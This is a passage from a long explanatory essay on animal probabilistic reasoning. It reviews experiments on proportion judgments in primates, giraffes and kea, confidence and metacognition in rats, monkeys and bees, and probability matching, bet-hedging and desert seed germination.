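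Those tests varied the difference between the two mixtures, which Eckert and colleagues measured by dividing the odds of a peanut in the better bucket by the odds in the other. With odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, this odds ratio is 16. The chimpanzees chose correctly 70% of the time when the ratio was 16 and 57% of the time when it was 1.5. People doing a similar computer task reached 80% at a ratio of 16. According to the statistical model, the limit of the chimpanzees' ability was between ratios of 2 and 4, but the data are less regular than this suggests, since the chimpanzees were correct 59% of the time at a ratio of 2 and only 53% at a ratio of 4.

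Chimpanzees that avoided the bucket with more carrots would also have done better at higher odds ratios, so the improvement alone does not show that they compare proportions. The worse bucket always had twice as many peanuts, so it had 3 times as many carrots at an odds ratio of 1.5 and 32 times as many at 16. The poor score at a ratio of 4 is better evidence that the chimpanzees were not just avoiding carrots. The worse bucket then had eight times as many carrots, a difference that apes can easily see, yet the chimpanzees barely avoided it.

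The chimpanzees may have compared the buckets one food at a time, then weighed the two differences against each other. In the 12:3 test, the worse bucket has 133 times as many carrots as the better one, but only 8.3 times as many pellets. Dividing 133 by 8.3 gives 16, which is the odds ratio. A chimpanzee that gave both comparisons equal weight would therefore be comparing the odds, even if it never represented a proportion.

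Apes do less well on the reverse task, when they see only samples and have to choose between the hidden populations. Eckert et al. (2017) found that apes chose the right population when its sample had both a higher proportion and a larger number of the items they liked. When proportion and number conflicted, they performed at chance. But the odds ratio in that test was only 4, which was also too low for the sanctuary chimpanzees.

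### Capuchins and macaques

Tecwyn, Denison and colleagues (2016), in *Intuitive probabilistic inference in capuchin monkeys*, gave the test to 19 capuchins, which are South American monkeys. When they could see both foods, all 19 chose a peanut over a pellet of monkey food ten times out of ten. But when one jar held only peanuts and the other only pellets, so the monkeys didn't have to compare proportions, they chose correctly only 61% of the time. They seem to have trouble following a hidden item from a jar to a fist, whatever is in the jars.

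With mixed jars, some capuchins chose the same side on every trial, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The others chose correctly 64% of the time when the ratios of peanuts to pellets were 240:60 and 60:240, and 68% of the time with 32:8 and 60:240, where the better jar had fewer peanuts. In the decisive control, the ratios were 100:200 and 22:200, so both jars held the same number of pellets and avoiding pellets could not help. Nine capuchins chose the better jar 58% of the time, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), and only three of them chose it on the first trial. Including the seven excluded animals would lower the figure to about 54%, because a monkey that always picks the same side is right half the time.

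The capuchins' result fits a weak ability to compare proportions as well as it fits none. The odds ratio in the control was only 4.5, and the sanctuary chimpanzees scored just 53% at a ratio of 4, so the result does not show that capuchins lack an ability chimpanzees have.

The evidence from long-tailed macaques is more clearly negative. Placì, Eckert and colleagues (2018), in *Long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis) can use simple heuristics*, tested eleven macaques with buckets of grapes and monkey food. As a group, they chose the bucket with the higher proportion of grapes more often than chance only when it also held more grapes, and then only slightly (64% and 60% of the time in two versions). They chose correctly 55% of the time when one bucket held 12 grapes and 3 pieces of monkey food and the other held 100 grapes and 400 pieces. When both buckets held 48 grapes, one with 12 pieces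 of monkey food and the other with 192, they chose correctly 59% of the time. Neither result differed significantly from chance.

One of these macaques, Maja, did much better. She chose correctly 12 times out of 12 when the buckets held equal numbers of grapes and 12 out of 12 when they held equal amounts of monkey food, but only 5 out of 12 in the 12:3 test. Placì and colleagues suggest that she could compare proportions but could not resist the sight of so many grapes. They also note that the method may be flawed, because disliked items can hide liked ones and a monkey might choose the bucket in which it can see more grapes. When they let Maja watch the grapes go into both buckets before the monkey food, she still chose correctly 10 times out of 12.

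As a group, the long-tailed macaques scored 61% (p = 0.06) when the amounts of monkey food were equal, almost the same as the capuchins' 58% in their decisive control. Tecwyn and colleagues called the capuchin result marginally significant, while Placì and colleagues counted the macaque result as a failure. Tests with nine or eleven animals and 12 to 18 trials each can easily miss a modest ability.

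### Ten Tonkean macaques

In *Are Tonkean macaques able to make intuitive statistical inferences?*, Beaud, Detourbet and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome these problems with more training and controls. Before the tests, each monkey had to choose correctly at least eight times out of ten in three consecutive sessions with unmixed jars. Of 23 monkeys, 13 went on to the tests and ten completed all eight conditions, with 20 trials in each. The items drawn also followed the jars' proportions, so a good choice sometimes brought a bean instead of a peanut.

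In the eighth condition the jars were opaque, and the monkeys chose no better than chance. The table shows the other seven conditions, ordered by how many peanuts the first jar held compared with the second.

| First jar (peanuts:beans) | Second jar | Chances of a peanut | Peanuts in first jar compared with second | Chose first jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128:160 | 8:160 | 44% and 5% | 16 times as many | 79% |
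| 240:60 | 60:240 | 80% and 20% | 4 times as many | 84% |
| 128:32 | 128:512 | 80% and 20% | equal | 64% |
| 56:14 | 168:672 | 80% and 20% | a third as many | 54% |
| 80:80 | 320:320 | 50% and 50% | a quarter as many | 37% |
| 32:8 | 256:1024 | 80% and 20% | an eighth as many | 43% |
| 20:20 | 640:640 | 50% and 50% | one 32nd as many | 30% |

The odds ratio was 16 in all five tests where the chances differed, so monkeys that compared only proportions would have done about equally well in each. Instead, the monkeys chose the better jar less often when it held fewer peanuts than the other. When the chances were equal, they tended to choose the jar with more peanuts. But the number of peanuts was not all that mattered, because they chose the better jar more often than not when both jars held the same number.

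These averages combine monkeys that behaved very differently. Beaud and colleagues conclude that one female, Ficelle, relied on proportions throughout. Six others mainly followed the number of peanuts, though two of these may have used proportions when the numbers were equal. The researchers suggest that two more, Barnabé and Olli, followed a rule called win-stay/lose-shift, in which an animal repeats a choice that was just rewarded and switches after one that was not. A monkey that did this consistently would choose the better jar about 80% of the time when the chances of reward were 80% and 20%, even without looking at the mixtures. The tenth monkey, Walt, fitted none of these descriptions.

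Judging by the individual scores, Ficelle may not have been the only monkey to use proportions. In the two tests where the better jar held fewer peanuts, Ficelle chose it 29 times out of 40, Olli 30 times and Walt 34 times. None of the other seven chose it more than 24 times. These three also showed no strong preference for the emptier jar when the chances were equal. Olli's apparent win-stay rule is weak evidence against this reading, because a monkey that prefers the better jar for any reason gets most of its peanuts there and will often seem to be repeating a choice because it was rewarded. However, Walt did surprisingly badly in the easiest test, choosing correctly only 12 times out of 20. Between one and three of the ten monkeys probably used proportions when the better jar held fewer peanuts.

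### Giraffes and kea

In *Giraffes make decisions based on statistical information*, Caicoya, Colell and Amici (2023) tested four zoo giraffes that preferred carrots to zucchini. Each test used two containers holding a mixture of both foods. The ratios of carrots to zucchini were 100:20 and 20:100 in the first test, 20:4 and 20:100 in the second, and 57:63 and 3:63 in the third. To pass, a giraffe had to choose the container with the higher proportion of carrots at least 17 times out of 20. All four eventually passed all three tests.

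In every test, the better container had at least as many carrots as the other, so a giraffe could have passed by always choosing the one with more carrots, or the one with less zucchini if the carrots were equal. Two giraffes began by preferring the wrong container. Nuru chose it 16 times out of 20 in the second test and Njano 17 times out of 20 in the third, and both passed in the next session. Njano had chosen the emptier container, which had been the right choice in the previous test. Caicoya and colleagues found no overall improvement over trials, but these two reversals look like learning.

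In a control, when giraffes chose the container with more carrots, the researcher gave them zucchini, which they liked less, from that container. They still chose it 63 times out of 80, so smell and hints from the researcher can't explain their preference in this control. But they could have been judging by the number of carrots rather than the proportion.

Bastos and Taylor had earlier given the same three tests to kea, a New Zealand parrot. The jars held black tokens, which the birds could exchange for food, and worthless orange ones. Valone reports that three of the six kea performed above chance in the first test and four in each of the other two. Because the mixtures were the same as the giraffes', the birds could have passed with the same combination of quantity rules.

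Success in another test is harder to explain by a simple count of everything in the containers. A horizontal barrier divided each container, and the researcher could only reach the items above it. The giraffes saw two containers, each with 40 carrots and 40 pieces of zucchini. Above the barrier, one had 20 carrots and 4 pieces of zucchini, and the other had 20 of each. One giraffe in four passed. According to Caicoya and colleagues, five of the six kea passed their version after training on how barriers work. *The Ape Lottery* (Eckert, Rakoczy and colleagues, 2021) found that chimpanzees failed to take a barrier into account. Animals that pass have understood something about which items the researcher can draw, but they could still be judging those items by quantity.

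### When new evidence arrives

The two-jar test gives an animal all the evidence at once. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) examined what chimpanzees do when later evidence contradicts what they have seen or heard. They worked at the same Ugandan sanctuary as Eckert and colleagues. They ran five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to Nautilus' *Chimps can change their minds*.

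In the first experiment, food was in one of two boxes. In one condition, a chimpanzee heard something rattle in one box and made a choice, then saw food through a glass pane in the other box and chose again. In the other condition, it saw the food first and heard the rattle second. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their minds when the stronger evidence, the sight of the food, came second. The conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports a sample of 15 for the first two experiments and a significant difference in both (p < 0.001). IFLScience's *Chimps can revise beliefs when confronted with conflicting evidence* reports that across all five experiments, the chimpanzees made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other one.

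Schleihauf and colleagues compared the chimpanzees' choices with a formal model of belief revision, which Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* describes as Bayesian. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two boxes is equally likely to hold the food at first, that hearing a rattle from a box multiplies the odds in its favour by 3, and that seeing food in it multiplies them by 20. A rattle from the left box raises its probability to 75%. If the chimpanzee then sees food in the right box, the odds become 20 to 3 in favour of the right, or 87%. The final odds are the same if it sees the food before it hears the rattle, so it should switch boxes when the rattle comes first and keep its original choice when the sight of food comes first.

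An animal that always followed the latest evidence would switch in both conditions, and one that always kept to its first choice would switch in neither. But a chimpanzee that trusted its eyes more than its ears would make the same choices as the Bayesian. It could have learned this from a lifetime of finding food, much as the crows learned the value of each sign. The first experiment therefore shows that chimpanzees rank these two kinds of evidence correctly, but not that they combine probabilities.

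The formal model adds more when the value of the evidence changes. The talk abstract describes an experiment with 22 chimpanzees in which an animal first chose a box because of a rattle. The researcher then revealed either a stone or a leaf from that box. The stone could have made the noise, so the rattle was no longer a reason to expect food there, while the rattle remained as informative as before if the researcher revealed a leaf, which could not have made it. In one condition of a visual version, what had looked like food behind blurry glass turned out to be a picture of an apple. The chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often when the researcher had undermined the original evidence, and the effect was similar for sight and sound.

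A fixed preference for sight over sound cannot explain this. The chimpanzees must have connected the evidence with its cause, or learned a separate rule for each kind of disappointing result. The second explanation is less plausible for the stone, because neither a stone nor a leaf is food and only the stone could have made the noise. However, these experiments test only whether the chimpanzees' confidence rises or falls when it should, not whether it changes by the right amount. The chimpanzees could treat a rattle as much stronger or weaker evidence than it is and still make the same choices.

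### A common inheritance or an occasional strategy?

Choices between jars, like the crows' choices between signs, can show that an animal ranks two chances correctly, but not that it estimates either one accurately. If an ape chooses the better jar 63% of the time, that doesn't mean it thinks the jar's chance is 63%. An ape that was sure which jar was better should choose it every time.

Where groups clearly beat chance with mixed jars, they mostly chose correctly about 60% to 71% of the time, though apes, giraffes and Tonkean macaques did better in some tests. Groups scored below 60% in several harder tests. Part of the shortfall comes from the procedure, since the capuchins chose correctly only 61% of the time even with unmixed jars. Training may explain why the Tonkean macaques reached 84% when proportion and quantity agreed, but most of them still followed quantity when the two conflicted.

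Placì and colleagues suggest that the ability evolved separately in apes and in South American monkeys. Macaques are more closely related to apes than capuchins are, so if apes and capuchins have an ability that macaques lack, either it evolved at least twice or macaques lost it. But the capuchins did not clearly pass their decisive control, while Maja, Ficelle and perhaps two other macaques seem to have used proportions. So the species may differ too little to need such an explanation. Even among the smaller apes, performance varies. Beaud and colleagues cite a study in which one of two siamangs passed the tests that set proportion against quantity, while the other siamang and two gibbons succeeded only when one container held only the preferred food.

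On present evidence, judging by proportion looks more like a strategy that some primates use occasionally than an inherited ability that all of them use readily. The evidence is strongest for chimpanzees, since two separate populations chose by proportion even when the other bucket held more of the items they liked. A few monkeys do the same, but most choose by quantity. Kea and giraffes can judge some mixtures correctly, but they have not been tested with a better jar that holds fewer liked items.

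Beaud and colleagues think that proportion and quantity may seldom conflict in the wild, so an animal that uses the simpler rule of choosing by quantity would lose little. Quantity could also be a good guide because a monkey in a fruit tree rarely has to take just one item blindly. It can pick out the ripe fruit and keep eating, so a tree with 100 ripe fruits and 400 unripe ones may feed it better than a tree with 12 ripe and 3 unripe. A monkey that chooses the item from the fuller jar may be using a rule that works well in trees in one of the few situations where it fails.

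## Do animals know how likely they are to be right?

An ape that picks the better jar 63% of the time may be slightly unsure on every trial, or certain on some trials and guessing on the rest. Researchers cannot tell which from its choices alone, but they can learn more if the animal can also show how sure it is, for example by staking time or food on its choice.

Confidence of this kind is the closest thing an animal has to a probability forecast of its own success. Because the experimenter knows whether the animal succeeded on each trial, they can compare its confidence with its accuracy over thousands of trials, much as Brier did with forecasts of rain. To test calibration and not just discrimination, the experimenter must also know what probability each level of confidence stands for.

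### What confidence should look like

The mice in the switch task seemed to allow for how imprecise their timing was overall. But confidence varies from one choice to the next, even when the task stays the same. Researchers define statistical decision confidence as the probability that a choice is correct, given the evidence the animal has.

Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, applied this definition to rats that smelled a mixture of two odours, A and B, and had to report which was stronger. Suppose a mixture contains 60% A. Because the rat's sense of smell is imprecise, it may perceive the mixture as 72% A on one trial and 47% on the next. If it chooses A whenever the perceived value is above 50%, it will be right the first time and wrong the second. In the model,

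confidence = Φ(*d*/*σ*),

where *d* is the distance between the perceived value and 50%, *σ* is the standard deviation of the rat's errors, and Φ is the same function as in the formula for the switch task. Lak and colleagues estimated *σ* at about 18 percentage points. The rat's confidence would therefore be 89% on the first trial and 57% on the second. The table gives the averages that follow from the formula.

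| Mixture | Correct choices | Confidence when correct | Confidence when wrong | Confidence overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 56:44 | 63% | 78% | 72% | 76% |
| 60:40 | 71% | 80% | 71% | 77% |
| 80:20 | 95% | 91% | 65% | 89% |

As the mixtures get easier, rats become more confident in their correct choices and less confident in their wrong ones. A rat gets an 80:20 mixture wrong only if its perception is off by more than 30 points. Misperceptions that large are rare, and larger ones are much rarer, so when the rat does choose wrongly, it has usually perceived a mixture just on the wrong side of 50% and has little confidence in its choice. With a 56:44 mixture, a misperception of just over 6 points is enough to mislead the rat, and many are far larger, so it is often wrong and confident.

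An animal that only recognised which mixtures were easy would be more confident about them whether it was right or wrong, so the pattern in the table is evidence of more than this ability. The absence of the pattern would be weaker evidence that an animal had only this ability, as Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019) show in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*. If an animal has good separate evidence of how easy a trial is, its confidence should rise with easiness even when it is wrong.

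### Declining a hard test

The simplest way to let an animal express doubt is to let it decline a test. Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, had rats judge whether sounds lasting 2 to 8 seconds were short or long, with the dividing line at 4 seconds. After each sound, the rat poked its nose into one of two openings to take the test or decline it. If it took the test, it pressed one lever for "short" or another for "long". According to Crystal (2019), a correct press earned six pellets, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining always earned three. On some trials the rat could not decline.

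The rats declined the test more often when the sound was close to 4 seconds long. Their accuracy fell on these harder sounds, but it fell less when they had chosen to take the test than when they had no choice. Foote and Crystal concluded that rats know when they do not know the answer.

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, replied that the rats only needed to learn how much food each response brings. In their model, a rat perceives the length of a sound imprecisely and has learned how much food each response brings, on average, when a sound seems that long. If a sound seems to last about 4 seconds, each lever brings food only about half the time, so a sure reward may look better. The simulated rat has no information about its own state of mind, yet it declines more of the hard tests. It is also more accurate on the tests it takes, because it avoids the sounds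 that seem close to 4 seconds, where most errors occur. However, the model predicts that being able to decline should improve accuracy at every duration, whereas the real rats improved only on the hardest sounds.

This is a strong objection to the claim that rats examine their own knowledge, but it matters less to whether their confidence is accurate. In the model, the average payoff of the better lever is six pellets times the probability that this lever is correct, given how long the sound seemed. That probability is statistical decision confidence. A rat that had learned the payoffs accurately would therefore have accurate confidence, whether or not it could reflect on what it knew.

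The size of the rewards is a more serious problem, because declining never brings in more food on average than taking the test. A rat that guesses at random earns six pellets half the time, for an average of three, and it also gets three for declining. Five of the rats took the test 97.8% of the time when they could have declined, and Foote and Crystal thought these rats had failed to learn what the openings did. The blog post *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022) points out that these rats were following the best policy.

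To explain why the rats declined, Jozefowiez and colleagues assume that six pellets are worth less than twice as much to a rat as three. In their best fit, the value of a reward is proportional to the number of pellets raised to the power 0.46. Three pellets are then worth 73% as much as six, so a rat should decline whenever its confidence is below 73%. But they chose the power to match how often the rats declined, so the result can't show whether the rats declined at the right level of confidence.

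Jozefowiez and colleagues also review tests of other species. Monkeys and dolphins behaved much like the rats. Pigeons declined hard tests more often, but they were no more accurate on tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. They may have recognised which kinds of test were hard without being able to tell which trials they were likely to get wrong.

### Waiting for a delayed reward

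When an animal declines a test, the researcher has no answer to score. The animal may also have declined because it was tired or inattentive rather than unsure. Lak and colleagues avoided the first problem by measuring confidence after the animal chose.

A rat smelled a mixture, went to one of two ports and had to keep its snout there to get a drop of water. If it had chosen correctly, the water came after a delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. If it had chosen wrongly, no water came, and eventually the rat left to start a new trial. The researchers also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials so they could see how long a rat would wait after a correct choice.

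The port resembles a patch that holds either one drop of water or nothing. With every second that passes without water, it becomes more likely that the rat chose wrongly. As in Charnov's theorem, it should leave when its expected rate of reward falls to its overall average. If *C* is its confidence, Bayes' rule gives

best waiting time = *τ* ln[(*C*/(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *kτ*)/(*kτ*)],

where *k* is the average rate of reward and *τ*, here 1.5 seconds, measures how quickly the water tends to arrive. If the rat can earn a drop every 10 seconds by moving on, it should wait 3.2 seconds when its confidence is 60% and 5.9 seconds when it is 90%. In both cases, it leaves when the chance that it chose correctly has dropped to 15%.

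Lak and colleagues collected 68,243 trials from ten rats. The rats' accuracy rose from chance on the shortest waits to nearly perfect on the longest. In all ten rats, longer waits went with higher accuracy even among mixtures of intermediate difficulty, so the link did not arise only because rats waited longer for easy mixtures. Waiting times also matched the pattern in the table. As mixtures got easier, rats waited longer after correct choices and less after errors.

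The researchers then injected a drug that temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues, 2008) had reported signals of confidence there during a similar odour task. With the region silenced, four rats identified the odours as well as before and waited just as long on average, but their waiting times predicted much less accurately whether they were right. Making a choice and judging whether it was right therefore depend on at least partly different brain regions. The objection of Jozefowiez and colleagues also applies here, because a rat could have learned from experience how often each perceived smell leads to water.

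### Speed and accuracy in honeybees

An animal's speed might also reveal its confidence. For *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023) trained 20 honeybees on five colours. Each colour brought sugar water on a fixed share of training trials (100%, 66%, 50%, 33% or 0%) and bitter quinine on the rest. The researchers then filmed the bees inspecting coloured discs that held only plain water and either landing on them or turning away.

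When the bees had to choose between the 100% and 0% colours, their acceptances were more accurate than their rejections, and they accepted the right colour faster than the wrong one. With blends of the two colours, which were harder to tell apart, correct acceptances became slower and less common. The bees also preferred the 66% colour to the 33% colour, so they ranked at least these two chances correctly.

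The difference between acceptances and rejections may reflect how bad each kind of error is for the bee. A bee that rejects a good flower can come back to it, while one that lands on a bad flower tastes quinine. The bee should therefore land only when it is fairly sure, so many of the flowers it rejects will be good.

MaBouDi and colleagues explain the speed of correct acceptances with a model in which a bee gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold that changes as time passes. The model doesn't require the bee to know how likely it is to be right. The bees did not stake anything on being right, and speed can be a poor measure of confidence even in animals that do. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that rats' waiting times reflected their confidence much better than their reaction times did.

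### Betting after a choice

Researchers can also offer an animal a bet after it answers. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* describes an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which rhesus monkeys saw six pictures, then had to find one of them among nine. After touching a picture, the monkey chose between two symbols. One brought a large reward if the monkey had been right and nothing if it had been wrong, and the other brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky symbol more often after correct answers than after errors.

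In a related task, two macaques watched moving dots and judged whether most were going left or right. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (Khalvati, Kiani and Rao, 2021) analysed their choices. On half of the trials, after the dots had disappeared, the monkeys could also choose a small but certain drop of juice. They took it more often when the motion had been weak or brief. When they passed it up, they judged the motion more accurately than on equally hard trials without this option, so their decision to pass it up must have depended on more than how hard the trial was.

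Khalvati and colleagues estimated how precisely each monkey saw the motion from trials that didn't offer the sure drop, then used this to predict its confidence on other trials. To predict when it would take the sure drop, they also needed to know how much the monkey valued it. They had no independent measure of this, so they chose the values that fitted best, 63% of the large reward for one monkey and 59% for the other. An overconfident monkey that valued the sure drop more highly could have made the same choices.

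In their model, a monkey is overconfident on hard trials and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. The odour table shows the same pattern. The rat's average confidence is 75% for the 50:50 mixture and 89% for the 80:20 mixture, which it gets right 95% of the time. A well-calibrated animal can still show this pattern, because calibration only has to hold across all levels of difficulty combined. Unlike the experimenter, the animal doesn't know how hard each trial is and has to infer it from imperfect evidence.

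### Macaques compare their own skill with a known chance

*Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that avoided the problem of valuing a smaller reward. Four macaques chose between two chances of getting juice, one of which depended on the monkey's own skill.

The monkeys saw two patches of moving dots, chose one, and then had to report which way its dots were moving. In the white patch, only 3% to 75% of the dots moved together, but a correct answer always brought juice. In the blue patch, all the dots moved together, which made the answer easy, but a correct answer brought juice only some of the time. The number of blue dots showed the chance of juice, from 10 dots for 10% to 90 dots for 90%. The researchers turned the chosen patch by 90 degrees before the monkey answered,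 so the monkey could not work out the answer while choosing.

All four monkeys chose the white patch more often when it gave them the better chance of juice. But when the hardest white patches were included, one monkey did not choose white more often as its own chance of success rose. The monkeys' choices depended less on their own chance of success than on the signalled chance, while 23 people weighted the two about equally.

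A monkey could do all this by learning a value for each level of difficulty, as the crows could have done for each sign. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore compared white patches of equal difficulty. A monkey should need to be surer of itself to turn down a 90% chance of juice for a white patch than to turn down a 10% chance. The monkeys did answer more accurately when they had turned down a better blue patch (p = 0.013). This suggests that they judged their chances afresh on each trial, but a change in alertness could have the same effect. An alert monkey might take on more challenges and see the motion better without judging its chances at all. The monkeys did not gain more accuracy in sessions where they took more challenges, but this doesn't rule out alertness that changes from one trial to the next.

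In three monkeys, the researchers also used ultrasound to disrupt a small area of the prefrontal cortex. The animals then began to avoid white patches, especially the easier ones, but judged the motion as well as before. As with the rats, the disruption affected how the animals assessed their chances but not how well they did the task.

### Calibration or only discrimination?

These experiments are good evidence that rats and macaques can tell their better choices from their worse ones, but none clearly shows calibration. Lak and colleagues' graph of accuracy against waiting time comes closest to a calibration plot, but it shows confidence in seconds instead of probabilities. Converting seconds into probabilities requires *k*, the rate of reward the rat expects from moving on, and the researchers chose *k* to fit the waiting times. A wait of 4.25 seconds implies 75% confidence if the rat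 expects a drop every 10 seconds, but 88% if it expects one every 5 seconds.

Even a rat that matched the model perfectly might not be calibrated. The formula for confidence is exact only if every possible mixture is equally common, but the experiment used seven, most close to 50:50. If those seven were equally common, the formula would give a rat that perceived a mixture as 68% A a confidence of 84%, but the rat would be right only 73% of the time.

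The macaques' choices between patches come closer, because the monkeys compare one probability with another. Miyamoto and colleagues estimated subjective probabilities from how often the monkeys chose each option. For both kinds of patch, the monkeys seemed to overestimate low chances and underestimate high ones. But a monkey that judged every chance correctly and sometimes chose at random would show the same pattern, because random choices pull the choice percentages towards 50%.

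In a stricter test, a monkey could exchange each answer for a signalled chance of the same reward, and researchers would vary that chance in small steps. Suppose that when the signalled chance is 60%, the monkey keeps 900 of its 1,000 answers, and 765 of those are right. When the chance is 70%, it keeps 800, and 700 of those are right. It has given up 100 more answers, 65 of them correct. The additional answers that a calibrated monkey gives up should be between 60% and 70% likely to be right, so this monkey would pass in that range. Researchers would first have to check that it judged the signalled chances correctly.

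## Why do organisms spread their choices in proportion to the odds?

A monkey's random choices make it hard to tell what it believes about the odds, but in many experiments the randomness seems to follow the odds. Suppose food is on the left in 75% of trials and on the right in the other 25%. An animal that always goes left finds food 75% of the time. If it instead goes left on a random 75% of trials, it finds food in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, of them. Psychologists call this probability matching, and always choosing the better option maximising. Matching yields a sixth less food than maximising, yet researchers have reported it in people and in many other species.

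### Which species match?

Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, cite older experiments in which monkeys and rats tended to maximise while cockroaches, fish and pigeons matched. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, list ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates as species that match, and think that matching appears in virtually any experiment with two options. Neither list is reliable, because both count pigeons as matchers, and the pigeons in the crow dispute came close to maximising. When one light was rewarded 75% of the time, they ended up choosing it in about 95% of trials.

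Saldana and colleagues gave people and Guinea baboons nearly the same task. They had to pick one of two or three shapes on a screen, and choosing one of the shapes was rewarded 70% of the time. By the end, all the baboons were maximising, with both two and three shapes. Among people, only 5 of 20 were maximising after 240 trials with two shapes, compared with 12 of 20 with three. Doubling the number of trials made little difference (13 of 39 with two shapes and 26 of 39 with three).

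What happens after an error also matters. In another version, a baboon that chose wrongly could then touch the correct shape and still get its food. Most of the baboons stopped following the odds and kept touching the same place on the screen, and only 2 of 13 seemed to maximise. Older experiments with such corrections also found less maximising in animals. Some reports of matching may therefore come from tasks in which animals lose almost nothing by choosing wrongly. People behaved the same with and without corrections.

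### A lineage that shares its luck

Matching is the best strategy in one kind of gamble. Take the insects that split their eggs between dry hollows, which suit wet years, and riverbanks, which suit dry ones. Suppose that 75% of years are wet, that an insect with all its eggs in the right place leaves 3 offspring, and that eggs in the wrong place produce none. If every insect in a lineage lays a share *f* of its eggs in hollows, the lineage multiplies by 3*f* in a wet year and by 3(1 − *f*) in a dry one.

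| Share of eggs in hollows | Average offspring per insect | Lineage's growth over three wet years and one dry | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 5.1 times | 1.50 times |
| 75% | 1.88 | 8.5 times | 1.71 times |
| 90% | 2.10 | 5.9 times | 1.56 times |
| 100% | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

Insects that lay all their eggs in hollows have the most offspring on average, but the first dry year wipes out their lineage. Yearly growth rates multiply, so one very bad year can undo many good ones. The last column, which is the fourth root of the column before it, shows what biologists call geometric mean fitness. Over many generations, the type with the highest geometric mean takes over the population.

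The best share is exactly 75%. If a fraction *p* of years are wet, the logarithm of the lineage's long-run growth per year is

log 3 + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is greatest where its slope, *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), is zero, which happens when *f* equals *p*. The 3 doesn't affect the answer. If a right choice left 3 offspring in wet years and 10 in dry ones, these numbers would only add constants to the formula, and the best share would still be *p*.

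John Kelly found the same result for gamblers in 1956. A gambler who must stake all their money on every race gets rich fastest in the long run by dividing it among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning, whatever odds the bookmaker offers. If two horses run at even odds and one has a 75% chance of winning, the gambler puts 75% of the money on that horse and 25% on the other. The smaller bet cancels part of the larger one, so this is equivalent to betting half the money on the favourite and keeping the rest.

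Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it lowers average success but raises geometric mean fitness by making success less variable. An insect that lays 75% of its eggs in hollows is bet-hedging because it accepts an average of 1.88 offspring instead of 2.25.

Exact matching requires that a wrong choice leaves no offspring. When a wrong choice left some offspring in Lo and Zhang's model, the winners sheltered by the river 90% of the time, though only 70% of seasons were sunny. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, recover the match by treating each type of animal as dividing its reproductive effort among the possible environments. An animal by the river leaves 3 offspring in the sun and 1 in the rain, so it puts 75% of its effort into sunny seasons, while an animal on the plateau puts in 25%. With 90% of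 the animals by the river, the population as a whole puts 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25%, or 70%, of its effort into sunny seasons.

Hedging stops paying once the environment is predictable enough. If a right choice leaves *a* offspring and a wrong one leaves *b*, the growth formula gives

best share = [*p*(*a* + *b*) − *b*] / (*a* − *b*),

up to a maximum of 100%. When *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the best share reaches 100% at a *p* of 75%, so a lineage that would match in the insects' world should maximise in this one.

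### Desert seeds

Many desert plants live for a single season, and a seed that sprouts before a drought dies without leaving offspring. A seed that stays dormant can try again the next year. Cohen worked out the best mixture in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). In a simple version of the model, a fraction *P* of years are good. Each seed that germinates yields *Y* new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a fraction *s* of the dormant seeds survive to the next year. The best share of seeds to germinate is then

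*G* = (*PY* − *s*) / (*Y* − *s*).

If half of all years are good and 90% of dormant seeds survive, the best share of seeds to germinate is 49.5% when the yield is 100 seeds, 45% when it is 10 and 29% when it is 3. The plant should therefore come close to matching the odds only if a good year is very productive. When the yield is low, a seed that stays dormant through a good year misses less, so more seeds should stay dormant.

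Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, tested this with desert Indian wheat, a small plant of the Sonoran and Mohave Deserts. They used old rainfall records to estimate how often a winter with enough rain for germination also had enough for the plants to set seed. They then counted seedlings and ungerminated seeds at four sites for four years. The averages in the last column come from these counts.

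| Site in Arizona | Good winters | Best share to germinate | Lowest and highest share observed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 11% | 10% | 0% and 97% | 29% |
| Gila Bend | 56% | 56% | 6% and 89% | 48% |
| Organ Pipe | 63% | 63% | 53% and 81% | 68% |
| Florence | 78% | 78% | 54% and 84% | 68% |

A smaller share of seeds germinated at the drier sites, as the model predicts, and three of the four averages are within about 10 percentage points of the best share. But Sentinel's average is low because of two winters with less than 10 millimetres of rain, when hardly any seed could have germinated. The prediction applies only to winters with enough rain for germination. In the other two winters at Sentinel, the shares were 18% and 97%, so seeds there did not stay dormant 90% of the time.

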